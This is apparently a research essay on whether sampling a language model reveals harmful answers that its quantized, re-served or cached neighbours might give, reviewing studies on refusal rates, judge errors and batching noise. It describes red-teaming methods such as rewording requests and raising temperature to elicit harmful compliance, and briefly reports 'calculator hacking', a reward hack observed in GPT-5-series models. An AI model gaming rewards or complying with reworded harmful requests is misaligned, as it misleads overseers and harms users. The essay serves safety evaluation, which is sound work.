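where C and k are constants that they fit to the ten highest values in the test set. Suppose the worst of 100 queries gets a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries, and the worst of 1,000 gets one once in 100 tries. Then −ln p has halved, from 9.2 to 4.6. If it halves again with each further tenfold increase, the worst of 10,000 queries will get a harmful answer 10% of the time, and the worst of 100,000 will get one 32% of the time.

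The researchers tested their forecasting method on four Claude models with queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest compliance rate among 10,000 to 90,000 queries, and the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Most of these tests replaced the compliance rate with something easier to compute, the probability that the model would produce one harmful sentence the researchers had written in advance. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, they sampled 100 to 500 answers per query and checked them for a keyword. In three of four cases, the method correctly predicted whether the worst query's compliance rate would exceed 50%.

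Angell and colleagues later did something similar with estimates of the actual rate of harm. Among 7,725 rewordings of the StrongREJECT requests, the rates on 30% predicted the highest rates among the rest well.

These forecasts extrapolate from some queries to more queries of the same kind, put to the same model. Jones and colleagues note that they didn't study changes in the kind of query. They also didn't change the model between test and forecast, and a neighbour could have a different C and k. To forecast the worst of many neighbours this way, someone would first have to test a fair number of them.

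### What a higher temperature can and can't do

Raising the temperature is an easy way to make rare answers more common. Suppose the first token determines whether a model refuses or complies, and the logit for refusing is 10 higher than the logit for complying. At temperature 1, the model complies about once in 22,000 samples. Temperature 2 halves the gap to 5 logits, and the model complies about once in 150 samples. Angell and colleagues cite work by Huang and colleagues, who got harmful answers from models just by trying different decoding settings.

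It's tempting to treat the extra randomness as a stand-in for small changes to the weights. The two work differently. A temperature of T changes the logit u(i) of token i by

(1/T − 1) u(i)

so every gap between tokens shrinks by the same proportion and the order of the tokens never changes. In the two-token case, compliance can approach 50% as the temperature rises but can't pass it. A weight change can raise one logit and lower another, so a neighbour can come to prefer compliance outright. It can also do this on one topic and leave the rest alone, whereas temperature acts on every token of every answer. A harmful answer at temperature 2 shows that the model can produce such an answer, but it doesn't identify a neighbour that would.

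High temperatures also produce more nonsense. Suppose the top token leads each of 100,000 other tokens by 20 logits. The others' combined probability is 0.02% at temperature 1 and 82% at temperature 2. Most of them make no sense in context, so an answer full of them is useless. Larsen's results suggest that this can matter even at ordinary settings. Labels were least stable at temperature 1, but compliance was also lowest there, at 3.0%, perhaps because the text was less coherent. A tester who raises the temperature should check that the harmful answers still make sense, and shouldn't treat their frequency as an estimate of how often any real version of the model would give them.

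### Judge errors at very low rates

Nobody reads three million answers, so these experiments depend on a judge model. Let θ be the true rate of harmful answers, s the share of harmful answers that the judge flags, and f the share of safe answers that it flags by mistake. The measured rate is then, on average,

sθ + f(1 − θ)

When θ is tiny, the second term makes up most of the reported rate. With a true rate of 1 in 10,000, a judge that catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 1 safe answer in 1,000 will report a rate about eleven times too high. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes this upward bias and corrects for it with estimates of both error rates from human-labelled answers. At such low rates, the correction requires a lot of human labelling. By the 3/n rule, showing that a judge wrongly flags fewer than 1 safe answer in 10,000 takes about 30,000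 human-checked safe answers, none of which the judge flagged.

The judges in these studies make mistakes. Larsen had two models label the same 35,005 answers, and they agreed on 89%. But of the 2,915 answers that Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled as compliance, Llama 3.1 70B labelled 940 as refusals. Claude also sometimes gave different labels to identical text. In Broadwater and Broadwater's study, one author scored 200 answers without seeing the judge's labels and rejected about a fifth of the failures the judge had flagged.

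False alarms probably don't explain most of the increase in flagged requests that Angell and colleagues found for Llama. If their judge had wrongly flagged 1 safe answer in 10,000 at random, about 63% of requests would have had at least one flag after 10,000 draws, whichever model answered. The figure for Olmo was 17.9%, including correctly flagged harmful answers, so the judge must have wrongly flagged fewer than 1 in 10,000 of Olmo's refusals. Llama's answers may be harder to judge, and some of its 74% could still be error. But random false alarms frequent enough to produce that 74% would have flagged only about 1% of requests in the first 100 draws, and the judge flagged 11%.

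### The same request in other words

Wording is a bigger problem for the case for sampling. Angell and colleagues had Grok-3 write 25 plain rewordings of each of 309 requests, and estimated the harm rate for each by reweighting answers from their deliberately unsafe version of the model. When one request asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated rate of harmful answers was about 1 in a million. When it asked how xenophobic beliefs could be "most potently spread", the estimated rate was 19%. If the first token decides whether the answer is harmful, a few changed words shifted the margin by about 12 logits with no change to the model.

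This is the worst of 25 rewordings, but such cases were common. With the original wording, 100 draws produced a harmful answer to 5% of requests for Phi-4 and 17% for Qwen2.5-7B. With the worst rewording of each request, 100 draws produced one for 31% and 64%. These rates are about the same as those from 10,000 draws with the original wording on the full set.

A tester who can draw only a fixed number of samples should therefore use a good part of them on different wordings. Even for the tested model, 10,000 samples without misbehaviour on one wording are weak evidence, since a user who phrases the request differently may get help on the fifth try. Rewording may not expose the same weaknesses as a change to the weights, because both can move margins a long way without moving the same ones.

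### Frontier models

The large repeated-sampling experiments used only small open-weight models, most of which were at least a year old by late 2026. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) does include two frontier models among the twelve it tests, but it measures how often prompts make a model use excessive computing resources, so it provides little evidence about refusals.

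A much larger OpenAI experiment sampled across many conversations instead of sampling each prompt many times. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. They cut past conversations off after a user message, had a newer GPT-5-series model write the next answer, and counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, they compared these forecasts with the rates in real use. Across three releases, the forecast and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. In June 2026, OpenAI announced in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* that it had started using the method before releases.

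The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 was on "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking (gaming the measure that training rewards) that had appeared in GPT-5.1. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the real rate was 35.2, 21 times as high. To find out why forecasts failed, the researchers also ran GPT-5.4 on its own conversations and compared the results with its behaviour in real use. The rates still differed, and this difference accounted for most of the largest errors. The likely causes were differences between the simulation and real use, such as tools that behaved differently. Even samples from the same weights can therefore give the wrong rate if the software around the model differs.

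The study also offers a rough comparison between versions. For GPT-5.4, the simulation did about as well overall as assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. But 11 of the 20 rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, and the simulation was closer on 8 of those. Successive releases differ far more than a checkpoint and its quantized copy do, so this doesn't test nearby models in the sense used here. The method also can't reliably detect a new misbehaviour that occurs in fewer than about 3 answers in 100,000. Most of the rare compliances in the small-model experiments would fall below that rate once they were mixed in with ordinary conversations.

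### The missing comparison

None of these studies checks whether the rare answers in a model's samples are the ones that a nearby model gives often. This would be fairly simple to check with Angell and colleagues' data. Someone could put the same 313 requests to a 4-bit copy or a light fine-tune of each model, note which requests the altered model often answers harmfully, and count how many of those the original answered harmfully at least once in 10,000 samples.

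The test's value would depend heavily on which model is sampled. Llama 3.2 1B gave a harmful answer to almost every request, so its samples would cover nearly anything a neighbour did, and the test would show nothing. Llama 3.1 8B's samples would cover 74% of requests picked at random. Phi-4 and Olmo would give a meaningful test, because their samples would cover only 27% and 18% of such requests. If nearly all of their neighbours' failures fell within those small sets, that would be strong evidence that sampling one model is enough.

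Even then, two different answers could get the same label. In one sample on making a fake passport, Llama 3.1 8B warned that this is illegal and then began a list of general steps, and the judge scored the answer 0.75. If a neighbouring model gave precise, working instructions, its answer would also be labelled harmful, and the comparison would count the first answer as adequate warning of the second.

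## Do hardware and batching differences produce failures that sampling misses?

The versions of a model that differ least from it have the same weights. The same weights can still give slightly different logits for the same prompt if a company moves the model to a different graphics processor (GPU) or if a change in the number of users changes the batch size. Under greedy decoding, these differences sometimes turn a refusal into compliance. Testers need to check for such flips separately only if sampling the model at temperature 1 wouldn't have shown the same compliance.

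### Why the same weights give different logits

Computers round after every addition, so the order of a sum can change its result. Most models run in BF16, a 16-bit number format in which the numbers just above 1 are about 0.0078 apart. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is more than half that gap, so adding 1 gives 1.0078. Starting with 1 gives exactly 1, because each small number is less than half the gap and is rounded away when added separately. In the 32-bit format FP32, both orders give the same result.

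A logit is the result of a long series of sums, many with thousands of terms. GPU programs called kernels compute these sums, and the order in which they add the terms can depend on the batch size, the number of requests the server processes together. The AI company Thinking Machines explains why in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. When the batch is large, each of the GPU's cores can compute a whole sum by itself. A small batch would leave some cores idle, so the kernel splits each sum among several cores and adds their partial totals, which changes the order of addition and therefore the rounding.

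The server's output is fixed once all the requests it is handling are fixed. It looks random to a user, who can't see or control the other requests. Many people blame the variation on GPU cores finishing in a random order, but when Thinking Machines multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times, the result was identical every time.

Batch-invariant kernels remove this source of noise by adding numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. They are slower. In *How Far Does Second-Order Linear Response Predict Quantization Mismatch?*, Lu and Ni (2026) measured 0.55 times the normal throughput on a server handling 32 requests at once. These kernels also may not remove all the noise. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026) cites a bug report in which greedy output changed between restarts with the batch-invariant setting on, because the software chose one kernel's settings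 by timing the alternatives.

### Small shifts matter near a tie

Under greedy decoding, a small shift in the logits changes the output only when the top two tokens are nearly tied. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one set-up. In another, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. The gap between the two logits differed by only about 0.12, but greedy decoding picked a different word, so the model computed every later token from a different text.

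The researchers ran four models of 7 to 8 billion weights in 12 set-ups, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. On AIME'24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, the greedy accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the set-ups in BF16. The standard deviation was 5.74 points in FP16, a 16-bit format with finer steps, and zero in FP32. The two models that don't write out long reasoning varied by less than 2 points in BF16. Reasoning models write thousands of tokens, so their answers contain more near-ties. On a larger set of 500 problems, more than 90% of the DeepSeek model's BF16 answers diverged somewhere, but accuracy varied by only about 1 point. So most of the changed answers must have reached the same result, or the gains and losses cancelled out.

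Fu, Martínez and colleagues measured the token probabilities directly in *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026). They ran each prompt 50 times alongside different sets of other prompts, on four models and four types of GPU. Probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9 varied noticeably, and those near 0 or 1 hardly at all. The logits themselves varied by similar amounts everywhere, so the difference comes from the softmax. If only two tokens matter and the gap between their logits moves by a small amount δ, the first token's probability p changes by about

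p(1 − p) δ

A δ of 0.1 moves a probability of 50% by 2.5 percentage points and a probability of 0.1% by about 0.01 points, to 0.11%.

Fu and colleagues conclude that serving noise probably has a real effect on text sampled above temperature zero. That is reasonable for individual words, but neither change in the example matters much to a safety tester. A compliance rate of 52.5% is about as bad as one of 50%, and a one-in-1,000 failure is still about one in 1,000. Serving noise would have to move the gap by about 7 logits to make that failure happen half the time.

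Studies disagree about how batch size affects the noise. Fu and colleagues found more variation with larger batches, while Yuan and colleagues found more with smaller ones. Lu and Ni found almost no difference between 8 and 256 simultaneous requests when the server used the same kernels for both. Serving software may vary in how it chooses kernels as the batch grows, which would explain some of the disagreement.

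### Batching and refusals

*A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) reports four experiments that provide the most direct evidence on safety. They compared answers to the same prompt under different batch conditions, always with greedy decoding and mostly with models of 1 to 3 billion weights.

The first experiment scored 31,410 answers from three models. Batching changed the automated scorer's label on 0.51% of safety prompts and 0.14% of ability questions, which suggested that refusals were especially sensitive to batching. A reviewer then read 63 of the changed cases and judged only 17 to be real changes of behaviour. In most of the others, the scorer had mislabelled something like a reworded refusal. The corrected rate was about 0.16%, or one prompt in 600. Only one person reviewed the cases, so agreement between reviewers could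 not be measured.

In the second experiment, which covered 15 models and 127,224 records, safety labels were no more fragile than ability labels. Between 0.00% and 2.39% of each model's safety labels changed. The type of safety training didn't predict which models were fragile. The best predictor was output instability, meaning how often batching changed a model's text at all, with a correlation of 0.909. Part of that correlation is automatic, because a label can't change unless the text does, but output instability is still useful for screening models because testers can measure it without a judge. The labels came from simple pattern matching. If a reviewer had rejected the same share of label changes as in the first experiment, the most fragile model's rate would fall from 2.39% to about 0.6%.

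In the third experiment, Kadadekar varied which other requests shared the batch and found no overall effect on safety, but the experiment could have detected only effects of about 4.7 percentage points or more. Kadadekar also confirmed that requests had shared a batch in only 22.1% of cases, which makes a missed effect more likely.

The experiments give conflicting results on whether flips make models less safe. After a correction to the scoring, the first had 26 changes in the unsafe direction and 18 in the safe direction, a difference that chance could explain. The second had 81 flips from refusal to compliance and 159 from compliance to refusal. In the third, 28 of 31 flips were unsafe. A greedy flip always moves away from the model's baseline answer, so if the model refused most of the near-tied prompts at baseline, most flips will be unsafe. The direction may therefore reflect the choice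 of prompts and models more than any effect of batching.

In the fourth experiment, Kadadekar tested the cause by rerunning 55 cases whose scores had changed in the first experiment, this time on one type of GPU. With the standard kernels, 22 labels flipped, all on safety prompts, while no labels or text changed with batch-invariant kernels. This is strong evidence that the order of addition caused those 22 flips. It doesn't show how common such flips are, because Kadadekar chose cases that had changed before.

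### What sampling at temperature 1 already shows

Suppose serving noise moves the gap between the top two tokens by at most s logits. Greedy decoding can then switch tokens only where the original's margin was s or less. If those two tokens have nearly all the probability, the original picks the second one at temperature 1 with a probability of at least

1 / (1 + exp(s))

For s = 0.12, that is 47%. If the first token determines whether the model refuses, a tester who samples such a prompt ten times will almost certainly see both outcomes, so the flip under greedy decoding reveals no new behavior.

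The argument is weaker when the texts split later. Suppose two servers write the same 40 tokens and then diverge, one towards a refusal and the other towards compliance. At temperature 1, the original may hardly ever write those 40 tokens, so it may rarely reach the point where the servers split. It will reach other points where its text could go either way, but these may not lead to compliance equally often. A tester can avoid this problem by giving the model the shared opening and sampling from there, though the sampled continuations may still behave differently from the greedy one.

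Experiments have tested only part of this argument. Kadadekar makes no claim about sampled decoding and doesn't report how often the models complied with the flipped prompts when sampled. In Larsen's experiment, Llama 3.1 8B's labels changed across random seeds far less often under greedy decoding, where the seed should make no difference, than at temperature 1. Serving noise may have caused some of the changes under greedy decoding, but the judge's inconsistency may have caused them too.

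Yuan and colleagues did sample their models, though on mathematics, using a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.95. They compared average accuracy on AIME'24 across six set-ups in BF16, and the table shows how much it varied.

| Model | Standard deviation with 16 runs per problem | With 64 runs per problem |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 1.72 points | 0.37 points |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 1.51 points | 0.88 points |
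| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.71 points | 0.18 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.60 points | 0.42 points |

The researchers attribute most of this variation to limited numerical precision. They may be right about the cause, since a rounding difference can make the same random seed produce a different text. But a real difference in accuracy between set-ups would remain however many runs they averaged. With four times as many runs, the average standard deviation in the table fell from 1.13 to 0.46 points, slightly more than the halving expected from pure sampling noise. So the set-ups seem to have drawn different samples from nearly the same behaviour distribution, which is what a tester would hope for. Six set-ups and 30 problems are too few to rule out a small real difference, and the results measure accuracy on mathematics, not refusal.

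### How close the neighbours are

Lu and Ni measured the distance between such neighbours in a way that fits the earlier coverage bound. They ran Qwen3-8B on 256 texts of 768 tokens each and compared the probabilities it assigned under different set-ups. Changing the kernels, or splitting the model across two or four GPUs, gave a KL divergence of 0.17 to 0.22 nats per text. Repeating a run with the same kernels gave identical numbers. A 4-bit copy of the model differed from the original by 29.7 nats over texts only a third as long.

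When the divergence between two models is 0.2 nats, the coverage bound rules out sampling missing a common behaviour, but not a rare one, because a few rollouts could account for the whole difference. Rounding errors are unlikely to be that concentrated. If the log ratio of the two set-ups' probabilities is the sum of hundreds of small, mostly unrelated errors, it should be roughly normally distributed across texts. A divergence of 0.2 nats then gives a standard deviation of about 0.63, so the two set-ups' probabilities for a typical text differ by less than a factor of two. Under this assumption, a behaviour that appears in 1% of one set-up's rollouts must appear in at least 0.15% of the other's, and about 2,000 samples from the other would probably include it.

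Lu and Ni didn't report the shape of that distribution, and their figure is an average for one model. The divergence could be larger than average on a prompt where the model is almost equally likely to refuse or comply, but sampling would quickly produce both responses there.

### Long agent runs

An agent sends a model many requests in a row, and each answer affects the next request, so one changed token can alter a command, its result, and everything the agent does afterwards. *Same Request, Different Answer* (Patodiya, 2026) measured how often this happens with prefix caching, in which a server saves its calculations for the start of a conversation and reuses them when the next request begins with the same text. Most serving programs do this by default. The reused numbers can differ slightly from freshly computed ones because the server computed them in batches of a different shape. *Towards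 Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (LMSYS, 2025) also lists caching and batching as reasons why the serving program SGLang gives varying output at temperature 0.

Patodiya ran 80 tool-use tasks with greedy decoding, one request at a time. With caching off, repeated runs produced identical tokens. Turning caching on changed the course of 37.4% of tasks for a 16-bit copy of Qwen2.5-7B and 82.5% for a 4-bit copy, averaged over ten task orders. Near-ties were about equally common in both copies, but the 4-bit copy diverged more because caching shifted its margins further, typically by 0.16 logits compared with 0.028 for the 16-bit copy. When Patodiya ran the 4-bit weights through the 16-bit kernels, divergence fell to 33.4%, so most of the increase came from the arithmetic rather than the rounded weights.

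Agent tasks may diverge more often than single answers mostly because they involve more requests, each of which can diverge. On single mathematics questions, caching changed 3.5% of the 16-bit model's answers. If each request in an agent task independently had the same 3.5% chance of changing, a task of about ten requests would have about a 30% chance of at least one change, not far from the 37.4% that Patodiya found. This comparison is rough because the two kinds of request differ.

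Patodiya's records also fit the argument about margins. In one pass with the 4-bit copy, 65 tasks diverged. At the point where they first split, the top token led by less than 1 logit in 61 tasks and by less than 3 in the other four. None of the 8,038 tokens with a larger lead flipped. At temperature 1, a token that trails by 1 logit has about a 27% chance against the leader, and one that trails by 3 has about a 5% chance. Sampling from those points would therefore have found the other token, usually within a few tries.

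An agent can take a different path and still reach the same outcome. Across ten configurations, caching on did better 12 times and caching off did better 7 times, but the agents solved too few of the tasks for a useful comparison. On the mathematics questions, caching changed whether the answer was correct in 20 of 1,300 cases, 13 for the better and 7 for the worse, so it had no clear overall effect. A different order of tool calls might matter more for an agent with access to a company's files than for one solving equations, but Patodiya didn't measure safety, so these results can't settle that.

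The coverage bound doesn't help with long runs. If the divergence keeps growing at 0.2 nats per 768 tokens, it reaches 13 nats after 50,000 tokens, though much of that probably comes from differences in wording.

In the earlier, more realistic example of an agent with three chances to refuse, lowering all three margins by 4 logits made harm about 65,000 times as likely. If serving noise lowered each margin by 0.12 logits instead, harm would become less than 1.5 times as likely. Serving noise can also lead the agent into situations it wouldn't otherwise have met, but so can sampling at temperature 1. One greedy run per task is a poor test of an agent, and repeating it on other hardware is an expensive way to get the variety that sampling provides.

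Caching makes failures harder to investigate. When the same set of tasks was repeated with the default settings of llama.cpp, a popular program for running models locally, the results of 20.0 to 28.7% of them changed, depending on the order, because the server's saved calculations had changed between runs. An engineer who replays a harmful run may therefore not see the harm again. Restoring the saved state made runs repeat exactly.

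Faulty or substantially different serving software can have much larger effects than rounding noise. Patodiya cites a bug report in which caching cut accuracy from about 78% to 60%, and a study in which changing only the serving software moved benchmark scores by up to 16.6 points. Samples from a server without the fault may not reveal such failures, so a developer should still run some safety prompts through the system that customers will use.

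## Does quantization change safety behaviour in ways that sampling would not show?

Rounding a model's weights to 4 bits changes the model far more than moving it to another server does. Lu and Ni measured KL divergence from the original Qwen3-8B and found it more than a hundred times as large for a 4-bit copy as for the original weights running on different kernels. At that distance, the coverage bound allows a behaviour to be common in the copy and practically absent from the original's samples, so only experiments can show whether quantization changes refusals that much.

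### How rounding works

Quantization replaces each weight with the nearest point on a coarse grid. The simplest method splits the weights into groups and gives each group its own grid. Khan, L and Misri (2026), in *Bits or permutations*, use groups of 64 and compute

s = max|w| / (2^(b−1) − 1)

q = round(w / s)

where b is the number of bits, max|w| is the size of the largest weight in the group, and s, the scale, is the spacing of the grid. The copy stores a small whole number q for each weight and one s for the whole group, and it computes with s × q in place of w.

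Take a group of four weights: 0.70, −0.33, 0.12 and 0.04. With 4 bits, the scale is 0.70/7 = 0.10.

| Weight w | w / s | q | Rounded weight | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 7.0 | 7 | 0.70 | 0 |
| −0.33 | −3.3 | −3 | −0.30 | +0.03 |
| 0.12 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.10 | −0.02 |
| 0.04 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | −0.04 |

If every input to these weights is 1, their sum is 0.53 in the original and 0.50 in the copy. A large model does millions of such sums for each token, and the errors partly cancel and partly build up. With 8 bits, the scale would be about 0.0055 and no weight could be off by more than 0.003.

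The largest weight sets the scale for its whole group. If the 0.70 were 2.10, the scale would be 0.30, and both 0.12 and 0.04 would become zero. When Khan and colleagues rounded the weights of Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, 16% of them became zero at 4 bits and 35% at 3 bits.

Some methods also store an offset. Khan and T (2026), in *One Model, Two Precisions*, measure each weight from the smallest one in its group, so that

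q = round((w − min) / s), with s = (max − min) / (2^b − 1)

This uses the whole grid even when the weights aren't centred on zero. The popular 4-bit methods GPTQ and AWQ use a few sample texts to find a rounding that changes the model's calculations less. *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (Twagirayezu and Mitra, 2026) used 128 samples of Wikipedia text for GPTQ. Such text contains few refusals, so a rounding that preserves the model's ordinary writing may still change its refusals.

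GPTQ and AWQ round only the weights, so their rounding error is fixed once the copy is made. Other formats also round the activations, the intermediate numbers that the model computes afresh for each token, and that part of the error depends on the text. Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto (2026), in *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*, tested GPTQ and AWQ alongside SmoothQuant, FP8 and LLM.int8(), which round both weights and activations to 8 bits. One huge activation can cause the others to be rounded more coarsely, just as one huge weight can. The researchers' SmoothQuant copy of Gemma 7B produced only invalid answers, which they attribute to such activations.

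### Refusals after quantization

Copies that still write well but refuse less are a bigger worry. Kadadekar's experiment with Llama 3.2 1B was part of a study of 51 combinations of model and format. In nine of them, text quality stayed within 2 points of the original's or improved, while refusals fell by 12 to 68 points. Seven of the nine were GPTQ or AWQ copies, and the study had 11 of those in total. Refusals fell by 55 points in the GPTQ copy of Phi-2, by 21 and 23 in the two copies of Llama 3.2 3B, and by 12 and 16 in the two copies of Mistral 7B. Refusals hardly changed in copies with 4 or more bits in GGUF, the file format of llama.cpp.

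Labelling errors probably don't explain the large falls. When a second judge model relabelled 11,470 answers, about 90% of its labels matched the first judge's, and all nine cases still held. The cause is less certain. Llama 3.2 1B's quality score rose by 8 points after rounding, which is odd and may mean that something besides the weights differed, such as the software or the way it formatted prompts.

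Prasad and Pal found much milder effects with AWQ. Attack success, the share of harmful prompts that get a harmful answer, stayed the same or fell in seven of nine models after 4-bit quantization. The clear exception was SmolLM3-3B, where it rose from 18.5% to 36.0%. That model was already the weakest before quantization, so sampling only the 16-bit version would have given a tester reason to worry about it.

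Which quantization method is safest depends on the model. In *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025) selected 1,067 questions that a model would probably refuse from an existing safety test, and had a judge model score the answers. The table shows the share of safe answers from two models after three kinds of 4-bit quantization.

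| Version | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit original | 93.1% | 84.8% |
| AWQ | 89.5% | 83.1% |
| QUIK | 93.3% | 76.4% |
| QUIP# | 84.4% | 79.5% |

QUIK was the safest of the three for Llama and the least safe for Mistral. Five human raters confirmed that it did little harm to Llama, marking 7.4% of the original's answers as unsafe and 7.8% of the QUIK copy's. They marked 13.5% of a 2-bit QUIP# copy's answers as unsafe and another 6.3% as gibberish or repetition. The study grew to cover 66 quantized variants of four models, and Twagirayezu and Mitra report that no method was consistently best.

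Twagirayezu and Mitra gave five models with 7 to 8 billion weights 450 harmful medical requests, using greedy decoding and GPTQ at 8 and 4 bits. They report relative changes, which can make a small drop sound alarming. Meditron-7B's refusal rate fell by 28.3% at 4 bits, but only from 10.2% to 7.3%, or about 13 requests. Meditron also follows instructions poorly, so its few refusals may not be good evidence about its safety training. The 17.8% relative fall for Qwen2.5-7B is more worrying. It was at most about 13 points, since no model refused more than 74.9% of requests at 16 bits. But the same quantized copy lost less than 2% of its score on medical exam questions, so someone who checked only those exams would have thought it almost unchanged.

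Quantization can also raise refusals. In Al Hakim and colleagues' tests of harmful requests in English, the share of safe answers fell in eight of the 14 usable copies and rose in six. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* reports a clearer case, from compressing the memory of earlier tokens rather than the weights. Llama 3.1 8B refused 93.1% of 520 harmful prompts at 16 bits, 94.4% at 4 bits and 96.3% at 3 bits, but only 40.6% at 2 bits. At 3 bits, it switched from refusing to complying on about 8 prompts and from complying to refusing on about 25. DeepSeek-7B's refusal rate had already fallen from 93.8% to 47.7% at 3 bits, so a developer can't infer a safe number of bits for one model from another.

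Safety tests in English can miss damage that quantization does in other languages. Al Hakim and colleagues used requests from a test that also has Korean and Arabic versions, and the share of safe answers in Korean fell in 13 of the 14 quantized copies. For Qwen2.5-7B, GPTQ barely changed the English figure (87.1% to 87.0%) but cut the Korean one from 81.3% to 74.5% and the Arabic one from 81.4% to 72.3%. The Arabic figure for Llama 3.1 8B fell even more under GPTQ, from 31.9% to 15.3%, but that copy may simply have been faulty, because its score on a multiple-choice safety test also dropped from 76.5% to 34.7%.

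The same researchers then kept the 60% of weights that mattered most for fairness and safety at 16 bits and rounded only the rest. This protected refusals, and Llama's share of safe answers rose from 15.2% to 66.1% in Korean and from 31.9% to 89.1% in Arabic, far above the unrounded original, although nobody had trained the copy to refuse more. So a slightly different version can also behave much more safely than the original.

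### Sampling and rounding side by side

Prasad and Pal come closest to a direct comparison, because they varied precision and temperature on the same models. Temperature affected consistency more than precision did. For vulnerable models, Prasad and Pal's measure of how often decisions flip reached 53.0% at temperature 1, even where average attack success changed only modestly. The combined effect of quantization and temperature was mostly smaller than the sum of their separate effects.

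One would expect this if rounding and sampling both expose the same weak prompts, since a prompt that already fails under one can't add a new failure under the other. But it doesn't prove that they do, because these results compare rates and don't show whether the 16-bit model also sometimes failed on the prompts where a 4-bit copy failed. SmolLM3-3B's attack success nearly doubled, for example, but the new failures could have come from prompts the 16-bit model complied with 5% of the time or practically never.

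Compressing Llama 3.1 8B's memory to 4 bits turned 0.8% of its refusals into compliance. When Larsen sampled the uncompressed model with five random seeds at temperature 1, the response's label changed on 23.6% of prompts. These figures are only roughly comparable, because Larsen used a partly different set of prompts and three labels, and five draws have more chances to disagree than two versions do. Still, resampling this model seems to change many more answers than this kind of compression does.

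Al Hakim and colleagues also varied the decoding settings for both the originals and the copies on one set of harmful requests. The originals' attack success rates were 9 to 13%, and the usable copies' rates differed from these by between −1.0 and +2.7 points. So the originals' overall rates were a good guide to the copies' rates on that set, though flips in opposite directions may have cancelled out.

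### Do flips fall where the original was unsure?

If rounding flips only answers that were nearly tied, sampling the original model will show both answers, and there is little left to find. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) tested this idea on multiple-choice questions in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*. They introduced flips, answers that change from right to wrong or wrong to right, as a way to measure the effect of compression. Across six quantization methods and seven benchmarks, accuracy stayed within 2 points of the original's, but as many as 13.6% of answers flipped.

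The gains and losses balance even though there are more ways to be wrong than right. Dutta and colleagues explain this by the model's smaller margins on wrong answers, which make those answers easier to change. On a test of general knowledge, the gap in probability between Llama 2 70B's top two options averaged 0.76 when it was right and 0.43 when it was wrong. A 4-bit copy changed 5.0% of the right answers and 13.2% of the wrong ones, and a fair share of the changed wrong answers became right.

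Something similar may happen with refusals. Mixtral-8x7B, one of the models in the memory-compression experiment, refused 72.7% of the 520 prompts at both 16 and 4 bits. But 10.6% of its refusals, about 40, flipped to compliance. Since the refusal rate stayed the same, about 40 of its roughly 142 compliances (28%) must have flipped to refusals, which suggests that its compliances were less stable than its refusals.

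In *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, the most careful study of flips and confidence, Blagojevich and Sunderland set out to measure how many flips a comparison would show without any quantization. They used two Cloudflare models, Clef-flash (9 billion weights) and Clef (27 billion), which choose one option from a fixed list, such as which of 77 requests a bank customer is making or whether an agent should call a tool. The researchers gave both models the same 2,400 decisions to make under 13 configurations, and compared each quantized copy with a 16-bit version running in the same serving program.

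| What changed | Decisions changed, 9B model | Decisions changed, 27B model |
|---|---|---|
| Server restart | 0 to 0.83% | 0 to 0.92% |
| Serving program, at 16 bits | 0.25 to 0.33% | 0.54 to 0.67% |
| Batch size, 1 to 8 | 0.33% | 0.62% |
| Kernel | 0.42% | 0.58% |
| 8-bit GGUF (Q8_0) | 0.88% | 1.04% |
| 8-bit FP8 | 2.12% | 1.62% |
| 4-bit GGUF (Q4_K_M) | 5.79% | 3.50% |
| 4-bit NVFP4 | 5.79% | 5.67% |

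The 4-bit copies changed 3.5% to 5.8% of decisions, while restarting the server or changing the serving program, batch size or kernel never changed more than 0.92%. The difference between each 4-bit copy and each of these other sources was too large for chance to explain. The 8-bit results were less clear. On the 9B model, the Q8_0 copy changed 21 decisions, while restarting the server for the NVFP4 copy changed 20.

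Blagojevich and Sunderland wrote down five predictions before they analysed any quantization results, and two failed because they had underestimated the effect of rounding. They had expected FP8 to change no more decisions than a restart, and changing the serving program to matter at least as much as 8-bit rounding. They also had to revise their idea of restart noise after three runs of the 27B model's NVFP4 copy differed from one another on 4, 22 and 22 decisions. Restarts changed which decisions flipped but hardly changed how many, since the three runs differed from the 16-bit reference on 137, 139 and 137 decisions.

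Most of this did not show up in accuracy. Over a larger set of 31,275 questions, the 27B model's Q4_K_M copy got only six fewer right than the original, but it changed 1,000 answers: 436 from right to wrong, 430 from wrong to right, and 134 from one wrong option to another.

Most flips occurred on questions where the original model's answer was uncertain. The 9B reference gave its top option a probability below 0.7 on 16.3% of the questions in the larger set, and those questions accounted for 86% of the NVFP4 copy's flips, 90% of Q4_K_M's, 98% of FP8's and all of Q8_0's. For the 27B model, these shares ranged from 79% for NVFP4 to 99% for Q8_0.

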